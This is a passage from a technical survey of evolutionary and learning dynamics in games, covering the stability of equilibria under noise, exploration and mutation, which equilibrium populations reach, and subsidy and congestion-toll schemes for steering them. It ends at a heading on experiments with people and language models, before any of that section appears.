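The change has the same direction as in the replicator equation, but at x = 0.99 it is about 50 times slower. Bouteiller et al. (2026), in *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning*, simulated populations of 200,000 learners using either policy gradient or a method that accounts for how other agents learn. The second method promoted cooperation in the stag hunt but delayed cooperative outcomes in Hawk-Dove. Learners that use it depart further from the replicator equation, in which agents respond only to current payoffs.

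The equation also assumes that actions affect payoffs but leave the environment unchanged. In a stochastic game, actions influence which situation comes next. A fishing boat that takes a large catch today leaves fewer fish for tomorrow, so the value of an action depends on future behaviour as well as the immediate payoff. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) analyses actor-critic learners, which estimate long-term values and use them to adjust their probabilities. It assumes that the estimates and the probabilities change at very different speeds. If the estimates adapt much faster, we can treat them as accurate for the current behaviour and again write equations for the probabilities alone, with long-term values in place of immediate payoffs.

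## Which equilibria survive learning in steps, with noise and exploration

The replicator equation describes learners who take infinitely small steps and respond to exact average payoffs. Actual learners change their behaviour in finite steps, judge actions by noisy payoffs and keep trying actions that look worse. Strict equilibria remain stable under finite steps and most kinds of noise, but a fixed amount of exploration can remove them. Mixed equilibria are usually unstable, although mutation or extra memory can stabilise some of them.

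### From one learning rule to a family

Exponential weights belongs to a family of rules called "follow the regularised leader". A learner adds up what each action would have earned and chooses the probabilities that maximise its expected score minus a penalty. The penalty grows as the learner concentrates on fewer actions, which keeps the learner from switching at once to whichever action is ahead. The penalty Σ x_i ln x_i gives exponential weights, and a quadratic penalty gives the rule from the previous section under which an inferior action can disappear in finite time.

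Under the replicator equation, Weibull's theorem shows that only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable when populations meet only each other. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, extend this half of the theorem to the whole family of learning rules, for learners who adjust continuously and know exact payoffs. The volume argument for the replicator equation carries over because, whichever penalty the learners use, an action's score grows at a rate that depends only on what the other players do. The proof also assumes that players use all their best replies at the equilibrium, which is true in almost all games.

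This argument works only if the state changes smoothly. Learners who update in steps jump from one state to the next, and noise can move them in any direction, so the proof for them must be different.

### Learning from noisy payoffs

Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Survival of the strictest*, prove that an equilibrium is stable and attracting with high probability if and only if it is strict. Here, "with high probability" means that for any probability below 1, learners who start close enough to the equilibrium stay near it and converge to it with at least that probability. Convergence cannot be guaranteed because a few misleading payoffs could drive the learners away permanently.

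In round n, each player updates its scores with step size γ_n, using estimates of its actions' payoffs. These estimates may contain both random and systematic errors. For strict equilibria to be stable, the systematic error must fade quickly enough that its total effect on the scores stays finite. The sum over all rounds of γ_n² times the mean square of the estimates must also be finite, which limits the total effect of random errors. For mixed equilibria to be unstable, at least one player must sometimes receive different estimates for two actions that it uses at the equilibrium.

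Drivers with a navigation app can find out afterwards how long another route would have taken. For learners with this kind of information, step sizes proportional to 1/n satisfy the conditions. Learners who see only their own payoff must also choose an action at random with some probability ε_n, because otherwise their payoff estimates for rarely chosen actions become too noisy. Giannou and colleagues allow step sizes proportional to n^(−p) and ε_n proportional to n^(−q) if p + q and 2p − q both exceed 1. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.35, for example, a learner could explore in about 9 percent of rounds after 1,000 rounds and 0.8 percent after a million.

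The proof for strict equilibria tracks a measure of the learners' distance from the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, its actions earn the most, so each update reduces this distance on average. Errors can increase it, but under the conditions above, their total effect probably never exceeds a small amount. If it doesn't, learners who start close enough stay where the equilibrium actions are best. The pull towards the equilibrium then adds up without limit and eventually outweighs the errors.

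A single round can move learners away from a mixed equilibrium. Suppose a learner in Matching Pennies, with payoffs of 1 and −1, shows heads half the time and uses exponential weights with a step size of 0.1. After one round, it finds that one side of the coin would have earned 2 more than the other, so it multiplies the odds of that side by e^0.2, which raises its probability from 50 to 55 percent. Learners therefore can't be sure of staying within even one percentage point of the even mixture, however close to it they start. This example shows only that they move about one step away. How far they drift in the long run depends on the noise and the step sizes.

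In the theorem, each learner is a separate player, so the result also applies to finite populations of learners. Suppose the populations of Morimoto and colleagues have 2, 3 and 5 members, and each agent meets the other nine equally often. At (0, 1, 1), each member of population 2 has nine opponents, seven of whom use A. That is 78 percent, above the population's threshold of 75 percent, so the equilibrium is still strict, as is (0, 0, 1).

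A population can still be mixed at a strict equilibrium if its members settle on different actions, as the 12 Hawk-Dove learners did in the previous section. If we swap the payoffs of A and B in population 2, so that its members prefer the rarer action, the game has three strict equilibria. In each, two members of population 2 use A and the third uses B.

The results above assume that learners score actions by their expected payoffs. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study a different score, which multiplies each payoff by the logarithm of the probability of the opponent's action and adds the results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Weibull's numbers, if the opponent cooperates half the time, cooperating scores 4 ln 0.5 = −2.8 and defecting scores 5 ln 0.5 + 3 ln 0.5 = −5.5. The logarithms are negative, so higher payoffs lower the score and cooperation spreads. They prove that this reversal occurs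 in every two-player game with a dominant strategy, even without noise.

### Sets of actions that survive

Games such as Matching Pennies have no strict equilibrium, but we can still ask which actions learners keep using. Many learning algorithms guarantee no regret, meaning that in the long run, no fixed action would have earned more on average than the learner did. This guarantee alone is weak, because learners with no regret can still use only dominated actions. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) gives a game where action B always earns 1/3 less than A, and D always earns 1/3 less than C. If both players use B together half the time and D together the other half, each earns 2/3. Switching permanently to A or C would earn only 1/2, so neither player has any regret.

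Boone and Mertikopoulos therefore return to Ritzberger and Weibull's faces, the sets of states that use only some of the actions. They state that a face is stable and attracting with high probability if and only if it is closed under better replies, even when learners see only their own payoffs. In the signalling game between territory owners and intruders, for example, learners who start near the closed face abandon the four actions outside it, whether or not their behaviour within the face settles down.

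How fast outside actions disappear depends on the penalty. With a constant step size, their probabilities shrink exponentially under exponential weights and reach zero after finitely many rounds under the quadratic penalty. Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, report a technical gap in the proof of stability, which concerns convergence from a whole neighbourhood of starting points. They also prove the same equivalence for learners who adjust continuously with noisy payoffs.

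### Why simultaneous steps spiral outwards

Under the replicator equation, populations in Matching Pennies follow closed orbits because a measure of their distance from the equilibrium stays constant. If two learners with exact payoffs instead update at the same time in finite steps, they move outward to larger and larger orbits. Bailey and Piliouras (2019) explain why in *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*. In a plot of the learners' scores, each closed orbit surrounds a convex region. A finite step follows a tangent to the orbit, which stays outside that region, so each step ends on a larger orbit.

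Near the even mixture, we can calculate the growth. Let r and s be the two learners' log-odds of showing heads, which are both zero at the equilibrium. With payoffs of 1 and −1 and a step size of η, one round of exponential weights changes them approximately to

r′ = r + ηs and s′ = s − ηr

The squared distance r² + s² therefore grows by the factor 1 + η² in each round. If the learners take turns, the second responds to the first one's new behaviour, so s′ = s − ηr′. The quantity r² + s² + ηrs then stays constant, and the learners move around a slightly tilted ellipse. The table compares these rules for η = 0.1, when a cycle takes about 63 rounds. It also includes "optimistic" learners, who count the latest payoffs twice and subtract the previous ones to anticipate the next.

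| How the learners update | Distance from the even mixture |
|---|---|
| At the same time | doubles about every 139 rounds |
| In turn | varies by about 5 percent within a cycle |
| At the same time, with optimism | halves about every 137 rounds |

Alternating updates correspond to a method physicists use to calculate planetary orbits over long periods, as *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) points out. They follow the closed orbits less exactly away from the equilibrium. In *Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games*, Wibisono, Tao and Piliouras (2022) note that alternating gradient learners exactly conserve a modified energy when their choices are unconstrained. For constrained choices, such as probabilities, which can't be negative and must add up to 1, they instead prove a limit on how fast the modified energy can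 grow.

The order of updating also affects how quickly average behaviour approaches equilibrium in zero-sum games. Under Wibisono and colleagues' bounds, reducing the error to a tenth takes up to 100 times as many rounds with simultaneous updates and about 32 times as many with alternating ones. *Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games* (2026) gives an alternating method for which ten times as many rounds are enough. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) describes how alternating gradient learners lose energy whenever they hit the boundary, where an action has zero probability. Eventually they keep cycling without touching it, while their average behaviour approaches equilibrium.

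Smaller steps weaken the outward spiral. With η = 0.01, the distance takes about 22 cycles to double, instead of two. If the step size shrinks over time, the total growth can be finite. For example, with a step size of 1/(n + 9) in round n, the distance grows by only about 5 percent in total, however long the learners continue. But learning also slows down, so each cycle takes about 535 times as many rounds as the one before.

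### Noise that never fades

Cauvin and colleagues keep the continuous time of the earlier theory and add only random shocks to the learners' scores. In any game, every player comes arbitrarily close to using a single action within finite time, however weak the noise is. Play can converge only to pure Nash equilibria, so it never converges in a game without one. Strict equilibria are again the only single states that are stable and attracting with high probability.

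Noise with no bias in either direction still increases the average distance from equilibrium, because of the same convex shape that makes finite steps spiral outwards. If a learner in Matching Pennies shows heads 73 percent of the time, its log-odds are 1 and its distance from the even mixture, measured by relative entropy, is 0.12. A shock that raises or lowers the log-odds by 1, with equal probability, leads the learner to show heads either 88 or 50 percent of the time. The relative entropy is then 0.43 or 0, which averages 0.22.

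In Matching Pennies and the inspection game, this distance grows without limit on average. The learners leave any region around the equilibrium that stays away from the boundary, and their average return time is infinite, although individual runs may still return. They keep moving between states in which each player mostly uses one action, without converging to any smaller set of actions.

Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, similarly find that learners move away from the mixed equilibria when they update in steps of fixed size after seeing their opponents' randomly chosen actions. In the limit, the learners play pure strategies with probability 1.

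Strict equilibria withstand noise in the scores, but not every other kind of noise. Cauvin and colleagues compare their model with two older ones, which differ in where the noise enters. Suppose that almost everyone in a population uses A, and that the noise affecting A and B is independent, with variances σ_A² and σ_B² per time unit. Their equations give the following average growth rates for the logarithm of B's share.

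| Noise affects | Average growth rate of ln x_B |
|---|---|
| a learner's scores | u_B − u_A |
| the reproduction of everyone using an action | u_B − u_A + (σ_A² − σ_B²)/2 |
| the payoffs that agents compare before imitating | u_B − u_A − (σ_A² + σ_B²)/2 |

At (0, 1, 1) in the example of Morimoto and colleagues, members of population 2 earn only 0.2 more with A than with B. If the noise affects reproduction, B can spread among them once A's variance exceeds B's by more than 0.4. If the noise affects imitation, even a state that isn't an equilibrium can become stable. For example, at (1, 0, 1), members of population 1 would earn 1.6 more with B, but B dies out when rare if the two variances add up to more than 3.2. To predict the effect of noise, we therefore need to know whether agents learn, reproduce or imitate.

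*Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (2025) finds that noise also drives learners outwards in games where players choose quantities, such as prices, instead of choosing among a few separate actions. In strongly monotone games, players' incentives consistently pull them back towards equilibrium, which partly counters this drift.

### How exploration removes a strict equilibrium

The theorem of Giannou and colleagues requires exploration to fade. A Q-learner with a fixed exploration rate T never stops trying inferior actions, because its log-odds of choosing a better action over a worse one stop growing once they equal the payoff advantage divided by T. Fixed exploration can destroy a strict equilibrium even without noise.

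Near the upper equilibrium of the three-population example, (0, 1, 1), almost all of population 3 and almost none of population 1 use A. If s is the share of A in population 2, the total share is y = 0.5 + 0.3s. The advantage of A in population 2 is then 4y − 3 = 1.2s − 1. At a rest point with exploration, s must therefore satisfy

s = σ((1.2s − 1)/T), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Solving for T gives

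T = (1.2s − 1) / ln(s/(1 − s))

Above s = 5/6, the right-hand side rises to a maximum of about 0.0478 near s = 0.958 and then falls. It is 0.0476 at s = 0.95 and 0.0472 at s = 0.97. The upper equilibrium therefore vanishes at T ≈ 0.048. We can ignore exploration in the other two populations, because at this T fewer than one in a trillion of their choices deviate.

| T | Upper equilibrium | Unstable equilibrium | Lower equilibrium |
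|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.833 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.99995 | 0.864 | 0.000 |
| 0.04 | 0.991 | 0.911 | 0.000 |
| 0.047 | 0.971 | 0.944 | 0.000 |
| 0.05 | none | none | 0.000 |

The entries are values of s. As T rises, the upper equilibrium and the unstable one move together, merge and disappear. The critical T is less than a quarter of the 0.2 that a member of population 2 would lose by switching to B. This small amount of exploration is enough because each deviation reduces the loss from further deviations. At T = 0.05, agents choose B 1.8 percent of the time when its payoff is 0.2 lower. The gap then falls to 0.18, at which they choose B 2.7 percent of the time, and so on until the population has switched to B.

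The switch can be slow. At T = 0.05, the share of A takes about 200 time units to fall from 99 to 50 percent, and it spends most of that time above 90 percent. Someone observing the population for 50 time units could easily think it had reached a stable equilibrium. Once the share falls below 5/6, reducing T to zero no longer brings it back.

In this example, exploration happens to remove the equilibrium that is worse for everyone. If all payoffs against A were 2 higher, every agent would earn more at (0, 1, 1) than at (0, 0, 1). The payoff differences between an agent's own actions would stay the same, so exploration would still remove (0, 1, 1), now the better equilibrium, at T ≈ 0.048.

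### What exploration and mutation can stabilise

In the inspection game, the same exploration rate, T = 0.05, stabilises the mixed equilibrium. It barely moves the equilibrium, but small oscillations around it now shrink by half about every 14 time units instead of continuing forever. Mutation also stabilises this equilibrium, as it does in Matching Pennies. At a mutation rate of 0.01 in the equation of Bauer and colleagues, the oscillations shrink by half about every 43 time units, and the populations settle with 19.9 percent of agents breaking the law and 40.4 percent of inspectors checking, close to the original 20 and 40 percent.

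Bauer and colleagues call an equilibrium an attracting mutation limit if mutation produces asymptotically stable states arbitrarily close to it as the mutation rate falls to zero. Every strict equilibrium has this property, and so does the mixed equilibrium of the inspection game. Stability at very low mutation rates doesn't guarantee stability at higher ones. For example, with random mutation in all three populations, the strict equilibrium (0, 1, 1) disappears at a mutation rate of about 0.018.

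Some games have no attracting mutation limit. In Jordan's three-population game, mutation at rate M lowers the real part of the unstable eigenvalues from 0.25 to 0.25 − M, so the even split is stable only if M exceeds 0.25. Bauer and colleagues prove that very high mutation always leaves a single, asymptotically stable state, but that state may be far from any equilibrium of the original game.

### Memory and knowledge of other players' payoffs

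All these learning rules are uncoupled, meaning that they don't depend on the other players' payoff functions. In the inspection game, 20 percent is the share of violators at which inspectors do equally well whether or not they check, so it depends only on the inspectors' payoffs. If the other agents knew those payoffs, they could calculate this share and adopt it. But agents who know only their own payoffs have no reason to break the law 20 percent of the time rather than 30, because at the equilibrium they do equally well by obeying or breaking it. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no uncoupled dynamics of the usual kind lead to Nash equilibrium in every game.

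Toonsi and Shamma (2026) argue in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that this obstacle also depends on how much learners remember. In the usual dynamics, a learner keeps track only of its current action probabilities. Toonsi and Shamma let it also keep other information, such as past payoffs or forecasts. They prove that for any finite game with an isolated, fully mixed equilibrium that meets a regularity condition, some uncoupled rule with extra memory converges to the equilibrium from nearby states. Almost all games meet the condition. They also extend the result to learners who see only their own payoffs.

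For example, suppose a learner keeps a running average z of each action's payoff p, with dz/dt = p − z, and follows the replicator equation with 2p − z in place of p. It then reacts more strongly to actions whose payoffs are rising. In Matching Pennies, small oscillations between two such learners halve about every 1.4 time units. In the Hawk-Dove game with a territory worth 4 and a fight costing 6, the same rule makes the mixed equilibrium more unstable, raising the positive eigenvalue from 2/3 to 1. If one learner starts to play Hawk more often, the other responds as if this will continue and switches to Dove even faster.

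Toonsi and Shamma prove that no single rule can stabilise the mixed equilibria of all games. They present two games that differ in who interacts with whom, and show that any rule that stabilises the fully mixed equilibrium of one fails in the other. Some mixed equilibria can be stabilised only by a rule with a memory component that is itself unstable, and a learner using such a rule may not find its best action even when payoffs stay constant. A rule that stabilises a mixed equilibrium therefore has to suit the particular game, including who interacts with whom. Each learner can follow such a rule without knowing anyone else's payoffs, but its designer may need to know them.

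## Which of several stable equilibria is reached, and how payments change it

When several equilibria are stable, the starting state and each population's learning speed determine which one the populations reach. Random errors can later move the populations from one stable equilibrium to another. A government can use payments to make an unwanted equilibrium unstable.

### The boundary between two conventions

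In the battle of the sexes, a coordination game unrelated to Dawkins's model of the same name, two populations meet only each other and choose between A and B. Agents who choose differently get nothing. If both choose A, the member of population 1 gets 2 and the member of population 2 gets 1. If both choose B, the payoffs are 1 and 2. The shares of A change according to

dx_1/dt = x_1(1 − x_1)(3x_2 − 1)

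dx_2/dt = x_2(1 − x_2)(3x_1 − 2)

Everyone using A and everyone using B are both strict equilibria, and there is a saddle at (2/3, 1/3). The boundary between the two basins consists of the states from which the populations approach the saddle. To find it, we use a conserved quantity like the one for the inspection game:

H = 2 ln x_1 + ln(1 − x_1) − ln x_2 − 2 ln(1 − x_2)

H is zero at the saddle, so the boundary must satisfy x_1²(1 − x_1) = x_2(1 − x_2)². Two curves satisfy this equation. The populations move towards the saddle along the straight line x_2 = 1 − x_1 and away from it along the other curve, so the line is the boundary. Everyone ends up using A if x_1 + x_2 starts above 1 and B if it starts below 1, so each convention attracts half of all starting states.

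Suppose now that both populations start evenly split and that population 1 learns twice as fast as population 2. At the start, A has an advantage of 0.5 in population 1 and a disadvantage of 0.5 in population 2, so each population moves towards the action it prefers. When two thirds of population 1 uses A, 45 percent of population 2 still does. From then on, members of population 2 also do better with A, and both populations settle on it. If they learned at equal speeds, they would approach the saddle instead.

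The faster population gets its preferred convention from this starting point, but not from all others. The boundary bends around the saddle, and the basin of A grows from 50 to about 54 percent of all starting states. The basin can't exceed two thirds however fast population 1 learns, because even an extremely fast population 1 would switch to A almost immediately only if more than a third of population 2 used A, and would otherwise switch to B.

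### When the slower population wins

Bergstrom and Lachmann found in *The Red King Effect* (2003) that in mutualism, where two species benefit each other, the species that evolves more slowly is likely to gain a disproportionate share of the benefits. The name contrasts this result with the Red Queen hypothesis, according to which fast evolution is an advantage.

A game from *The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor, 2017) shows why the two results differ. Each agent either demands the larger share or gives way. If one demands and the other gives way, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both demand, they get nothing, and if both give way, they get k each. When k is zero, this is the battle of the sexes with the actions relabelled. Demanding is better when the share of opponents who demand is below (2 − k)/(3 − k). The last column below gives the share of starting states that lead to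 the faster population's preferred outcome when that population learns twice as fast as the other.

| k | Demanding is better below | Faster population wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 54% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 1/3 | 46% |

If half of each population demands at first and k is zero, demanding is initially better, so the faster population is the first to demand consistently and the slower one then has to give way. If k is 1.5, giving way is initially better, so the faster population gives way and the slower one can then demand. O'Connor compares this to the game of chicken, in which a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve.

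Whether speed helps depends on which action is better against the other population's initial behaviour. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, find that the advantage can also shift from one species to the other when they have unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners.

### Speed and stability

Learning speed never changes the stability of a strict equilibrium, because it only multiplies each negative eigenvalue by a positive number. It can change the stability of a mixed equilibrium when agents also meet their own population, as in the random game from Song and colleagues. Another example is Matching Pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, where 80 percent of each agent's opponents come from the other population (κ = 0.8). Members of population 1 want to match their opponents, and members of population 2 want to differ from them. If heads becomes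 slightly too common in one population, encounters within that population increase the excess in population 1 but reduce it in population 2. With speeds γ_1 and γ_2, the real part of the eigenvalues at the even mixture is 0.1(γ_1 − γ_2). Small oscillations therefore halve about every seven time units when γ_1 = 1 and γ_2 = 2, and double in the same time when the speeds are swapped.

### Small groups

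Group size alone can make one group adapt faster than another. *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* (Bruner, 2017) models agents who recognise which group an opponent belongs to and can treat the two groups differently. If a minority makes up 20 percent of all agents, its members meet the majority in 80 percent of their encounters, while majority members meet the minority in 20 percent. Behaviour towards the other group therefore matters four times as much to a minority member's payoff, and the minority adapts to the majority roughly four times as fast as the majority adapts to it.

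In Bruner's model, two agents divide 10 units. Each demands 4, 5 or 6, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 10. Against opponents who make the three demands equally often, demanding 4 earns 4 on average, demanding 5 earns 3.3 and demanding 6 earns 2. The minority often learns quickly to demand 4, and the majority then learns to demand 6. In simulations with equally large groups, nearly 60 percent of runs ended in an equal split between the groups, and the rest favoured each group equally often. With a minority of 1 percent, about 62 percent of runs ended with the minority getting 4 and the majority 6, and fewer than 7 percent ended with the reverse.

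Small groups did better in the battle of the sexes. A minority of 5 percent got its preferred meeting place in more than 64 percent of runs. This is again because of what works best at the start, when the majority is evenly divided and going to one's favourite place is a good reply.

Bruner finds no such effect under best-response dynamics, in which the same fraction of each group switches to its best reply in each period, because both groups then adapt equally fast. Agents in O'Connor's simulations also choose best replies, but based on a limited memory of past encounters. The effect returns because minority members meet the majority more often than the reverse, and so update their memories of the other group faster. The effect also depends on the size of the demands. When the smallest demand is only 1 or 2 units out of 10, the minority has a slight advantage, but risk aversion reverses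 this.

These simulations show that a minority can end up worse off without any prejudice or difference in ability. Bruner doesn't claim that this mechanism explains most actual cases of disadvantage. It also requires agents to recognise groups fairly reliably. With a minority of 25 percent, the effect disappears if agents misidentify opponents more than about 5 percent of the time.

If agents can't recognise groups and meet anyone at random, population size has a different effect. In the battle of the sexes under aggregate matching, population 1 prefers A when the share y of all agents playing A is above 1/3, and population 2 prefers it when y is above 2/3. Suppose each population starts with its own favourite and population 1 makes up 80 percent of all agents. Then y starts at 0.8, so population 2 switches to A and the majority gets its preferred convention. If neither population exceeds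 two thirds of the total, both keep their own convention.

### Selection by rare errors

In the model so far, populations that reach a strict equilibrium stay there. In a finite population, enough agents could be making mistakes at the same time to push the others towards a different equilibrium. Suppose one agent at a time reconsiders its action and chooses its best reply, but errs with a small probability ε. As ε approaches zero, the populations spend almost all their time at the equilibrium that takes the most errors to leave, which is called stochastically stable.

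*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) gives the number of errors for two populations that meet only each other. It is the smaller of the number population 1 must make before population 2 wants to switch and the number population 2 must make before population 1 wants to switch.

For example, the battle of the sexes might have 60 agents in population 1 and 90 in population 2. If everyone uses A, members of population 2 become indifferent once a third of population 1 has switched to B, which takes 20 errors. If everyone uses B, members of population 1 become indifferent once a third of population 2 has switched to A, which takes 30 errors. Leaving convention B takes more errors, so B is stochastically stable. In general, the convention that the larger population prefers is stochastically stable, and neither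 convention has an advantage if the populations are equally large.

The same counting method works for the three populations of Morimoto and colleagues. With 100 agents in total, five errors can lower y from 0.8 to population 2's threshold of 0.75, but raising y from 0.5 to that threshold takes 25. Errors therefore select (0, 0, 1). Everyone also earns more at this equilibrium, but as with exploration, that is a coincidence.

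Selection by errors can take too long to matter. With an error rate of 1 percent, the probability of 20 errors in a row is 10⁻⁴⁰. *Metastability in Stochastic Replicator Dynamics* (Avrachenkov and Borkar, 2018) analyses how long populations with noisy payoffs stay near an equilibrium before the noise drives them away. It compares such equilibria to supercooled water, which stays liquid until disturbed. For large populations, the starting state is usually a better guide than stochastic stability. But in the battle of the sexes with groups of six and nine agents, selection requires only two or three errors, so it could happen within an observable time.

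Attitudes to risk can change which equilibrium errors select. Mohammadi and colleagues let agents evaluate an uncertain payoff R as

(1/β) ln E[e^(βR)]

where E denotes the average over possible opponents. A negative β gives more weight to low payoffs, as a risk-averse agent would, and a positive β gives more weight to high ones. As β approaches zero, the value approaches the ordinary average.

In their example, a member of population 1 who uses A gets 7 if the opponent also uses A and 1 otherwise, while B always gives 4. A member of population 2 gets 5 from A and 1 from B if the opponent uses A, and 4 from A and 6 from B if the opponent uses B. With 100 risk-neutral agents in each population, it takes 50 errors to leave convention A and 34 to leave B, so A is stochastically stable. If population 1 is instead risk-averse, with a β of −0.5, its members value an even chance of 7 or 1 at only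 2.3. It then takes only 19 errors to leave A and still 34 to leave B, so B becomes stochastically stable, although population 1 prefers A.

Mohammadi and colleagues also prove that risk attitudes don't matter in one case. Suppose that, for both populations, one action gives a higher payoff both when everyone coordinates on it and when the agents fail to coordinate. The convention of playing that action is then stochastically stable for any values of β, if both populations are large enough.

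The simulations ran 250 times for each combination of risk attitudes, starting from an even split. More runs ended at A as population 1 became more risk-seeking. However, each run lasted only 1,500 revisions with an error probability of about 1 in 22,000, so most runs contained no errors. The simulations therefore show where learning leads from an even split, but don't test how errors move populations between conventions.

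### A subsidy that doesn't depend on group membership

A government may not want to leave the outcome to the starting state or to chance. In the scheme of Morimoto and colleagues, it chooses a target y_i* for the total share of each action i and spends an average of d per agent. It assigns a fraction y_i* of the budget to action i and divides this equally among the agents who use it, so each gets

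d·y_i*/y_i

The government doesn't need to know which population an agent belongs to. It observes only the total shares, and its spending is always d per agent. With two actions, where y is the total share of A and y* is its target, the subsidy changes the advantage of A by

d(y* − y)/(y(1 − y))

This is positive when A is too rare and negative when it is too common.

Morimoto and colleagues prove that the populations reach the target state x* from every starting state in which all actions are in use, if three conditions hold. First, x* must be the only rest point of the original equation with the target totals. The second and third conditions use

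F_1 = Σ_k v^k [u^k(x^k*, y) − u^k(x^k, y)]

which measures how much better agents would do on average by using the target mixture x^k* of their population against current opponents. F_1 must not be negative at any state that has the target totals. Finally, d must be positive and large enough that F_1 + dF_2 is positive at all other states, with some margin, where

F_2 = Σ_i (y_i*)²/y_i − 1

F_2 is zero when the totals equal their targets and positive otherwise. The proof uses the relative entropy between the target and the current state, weighted by population size. This entropy changes at the rate −(F_1 + dF_2), so if d is large enough, it falls until the populations reach the target.

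In the three-population example, the only stable equilibria without a subsidy are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Morimoto and colleagues first choose (1, 1, 1), where everyone uses A, as the target and show that d = 1.2 is enough. In fact, d only needs to exceed 1.12. At (0, 1, 1), a member of population 1 earns 1.4 less with A than with B, and the subsidy for using A is d/0.8. If d is below 1.12, the subsidy doesn't make up the difference, and (0, 1, 1) remains stable.

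Their second target is (0, 1, 1), with y* = 0.8, and they use d = 1.5. Any d above 5/6 is enough, because at (0, 0, 1) members of population 2 earn 1 less with A, and the subsidy raises the advantage of A by 1.2d.

### When the payments can stop

At the second target, an agent using A receives d × 0.8/0.8 = d, and an agent using B receives d × 0.2/0.2 = d. Switching doesn't change the payment, so the subsidy doesn't affect incentives there. Since (0, 1, 1) is a strict equilibrium of the original game, the government can stop paying once the populations are close to it.

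At (1, 1, 1), users of A receive d and a user of B would receive nothing. The government has to keep paying to keep population 1 on A. If it stopped, members of population 1 would each gain 1 by switching to B, so the population would return to B and y would fall from 1 to 0.8. This is still above population 2's threshold, so the populations would settle at (0, 1, 1).

A government may have to keep making payments even if they cancel at the target. Suppose the target is the unstable equilibrium (0, 5/6, 1), where y is 0.75. The theorem doesn't apply, because (1, 1/6, 1) also gives y = 0.75, but linearising the equation shows that the target is asymptotically stable when d is above 0.75. All agents receive the same amount at the target, but the government must keep the scheme in place to correct any deviation.

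The scheme can also require very large individual payments. If only 1 percent of agents use A, the target is y* = 1 and d is 1.2, each agent who uses A receives 120. The theorem allows payments this large because it assumes continuous adjustment. For learners who use exponential weights with a step size of 0.1, a payment of 120 would multiply the odds of choosing A by e¹², or about 160,000, in a single round. They could then overshoot a target that keeps both actions in use.

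### Congestion pricing

In papers published in 2002 and 2005, William Sandholm proposed instead that a planner charge each driver for the delay they currently cause to others. With these tolls, the game is a potential game whose potential function is the drivers' total welfare, so selfish adjustment raises welfare. The planner doesn't have to calculate the target in advance, but Sandholm's model assumes that all drivers value their time equally.

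*From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (Fujishima, 2025) drops this assumption. The cost of a delay depends on who is on the road, but the planner sees only the number of cars. In an example with two equally large populations and two routes, travel time on a route equals the share of all drivers who use it. An hour costs 0.5 to drivers in population 1 and 1.5 to those in population 2. Without tolls, half of all drivers use each route, and the average time cost is 0.5. At one optimum, all of population 1 and a sixth of population 2 use the first route, while the rest of population 2 uses the second, which is faster. This lowers the average time cost to 0.479. The other optimum is the same with the routes exchanged.

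Fujishima's planner calculates the optimum and then sets tolls as if each route always carried its optimal mix of drivers. In that mix, the average value of time is 0.643 on the first route and 1.5 on the second, so the tolls are 0.643 and 1.5 times each route's current share of drivers. The assumed averages are usually wrong at first, but they become correct as drivers approach the optimum. For models with two populations and two separate routes, Fujishima proves that drivers approach the optimum from any starting state in which both populations use both routes.

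A planner who could observe every driver's population and charged the true current cost would not have this guarantee, because the game would also have an equilibrium at a saddle point of the welfare function. This is a minor problem in the two-route example, because only starting states on a single curve lead to the saddle point, and all others lead to one of the two optima.

Fujishima's tolls and Morimoto and colleagues' subsidies depend only on total shares, but the planner must know the payoff functions and population sizes to set them. In 2021, Ratul Lahkar and Saptarshi Mukherjee studied the reverse case, where the planner doesn't know agents' preferences but can observe what each population does.

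### Who chooses the target, and who pays

Morimoto and colleagues let the government choose the target, and their theorem holds for bad targets as well as good ones. The table shows the agents' payoffs in the paper's example before any subsidy.

| State | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.35 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.02 |
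| (1, 1, 1) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.80 |

No population earns more at either of the two targets than at (0, 0, 1), which is stable without a subsidy. To move the populations from (0, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 1), a government could set y* = 0.5. Any d above 0.107 would then make members of population 2 switch to B, and the payments could stop once they had switched. This is much cheaper than either example, but the theorem doesn't cover it because (1, 1, 0) has the same total share as (0, 0, 1).

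One way to fund the subsidy is a capitation tax, an equal charge on every agent, as Ushio, Kanazawa and others did for computer networks in *A control method of selfish routing based on replicator dynamics*. The tax doesn't change payoff differences, so it doesn't affect the dynamics. If the tax equals d, all agents get their money back at the target. Until then, agents whose action is more common than at the target pay those whose action is less common.

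Tolls can leave drivers worse off if the planner keeps the revenue. At Fujishima's optimum, the average driver pays 0.479 in tolls and saves only 0.021 in time costs. If the planner returns the revenue in equal amounts, the cost per driver falls from 0.25 to 0.19 in population 1 but rises from 0.75 to 0.77 in population 2. Total welfare is higher, but the drivers in population 2, who value their time most, would vote against the tolls unless they received a larger share of the revenue.

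## What experiments with people and language models show

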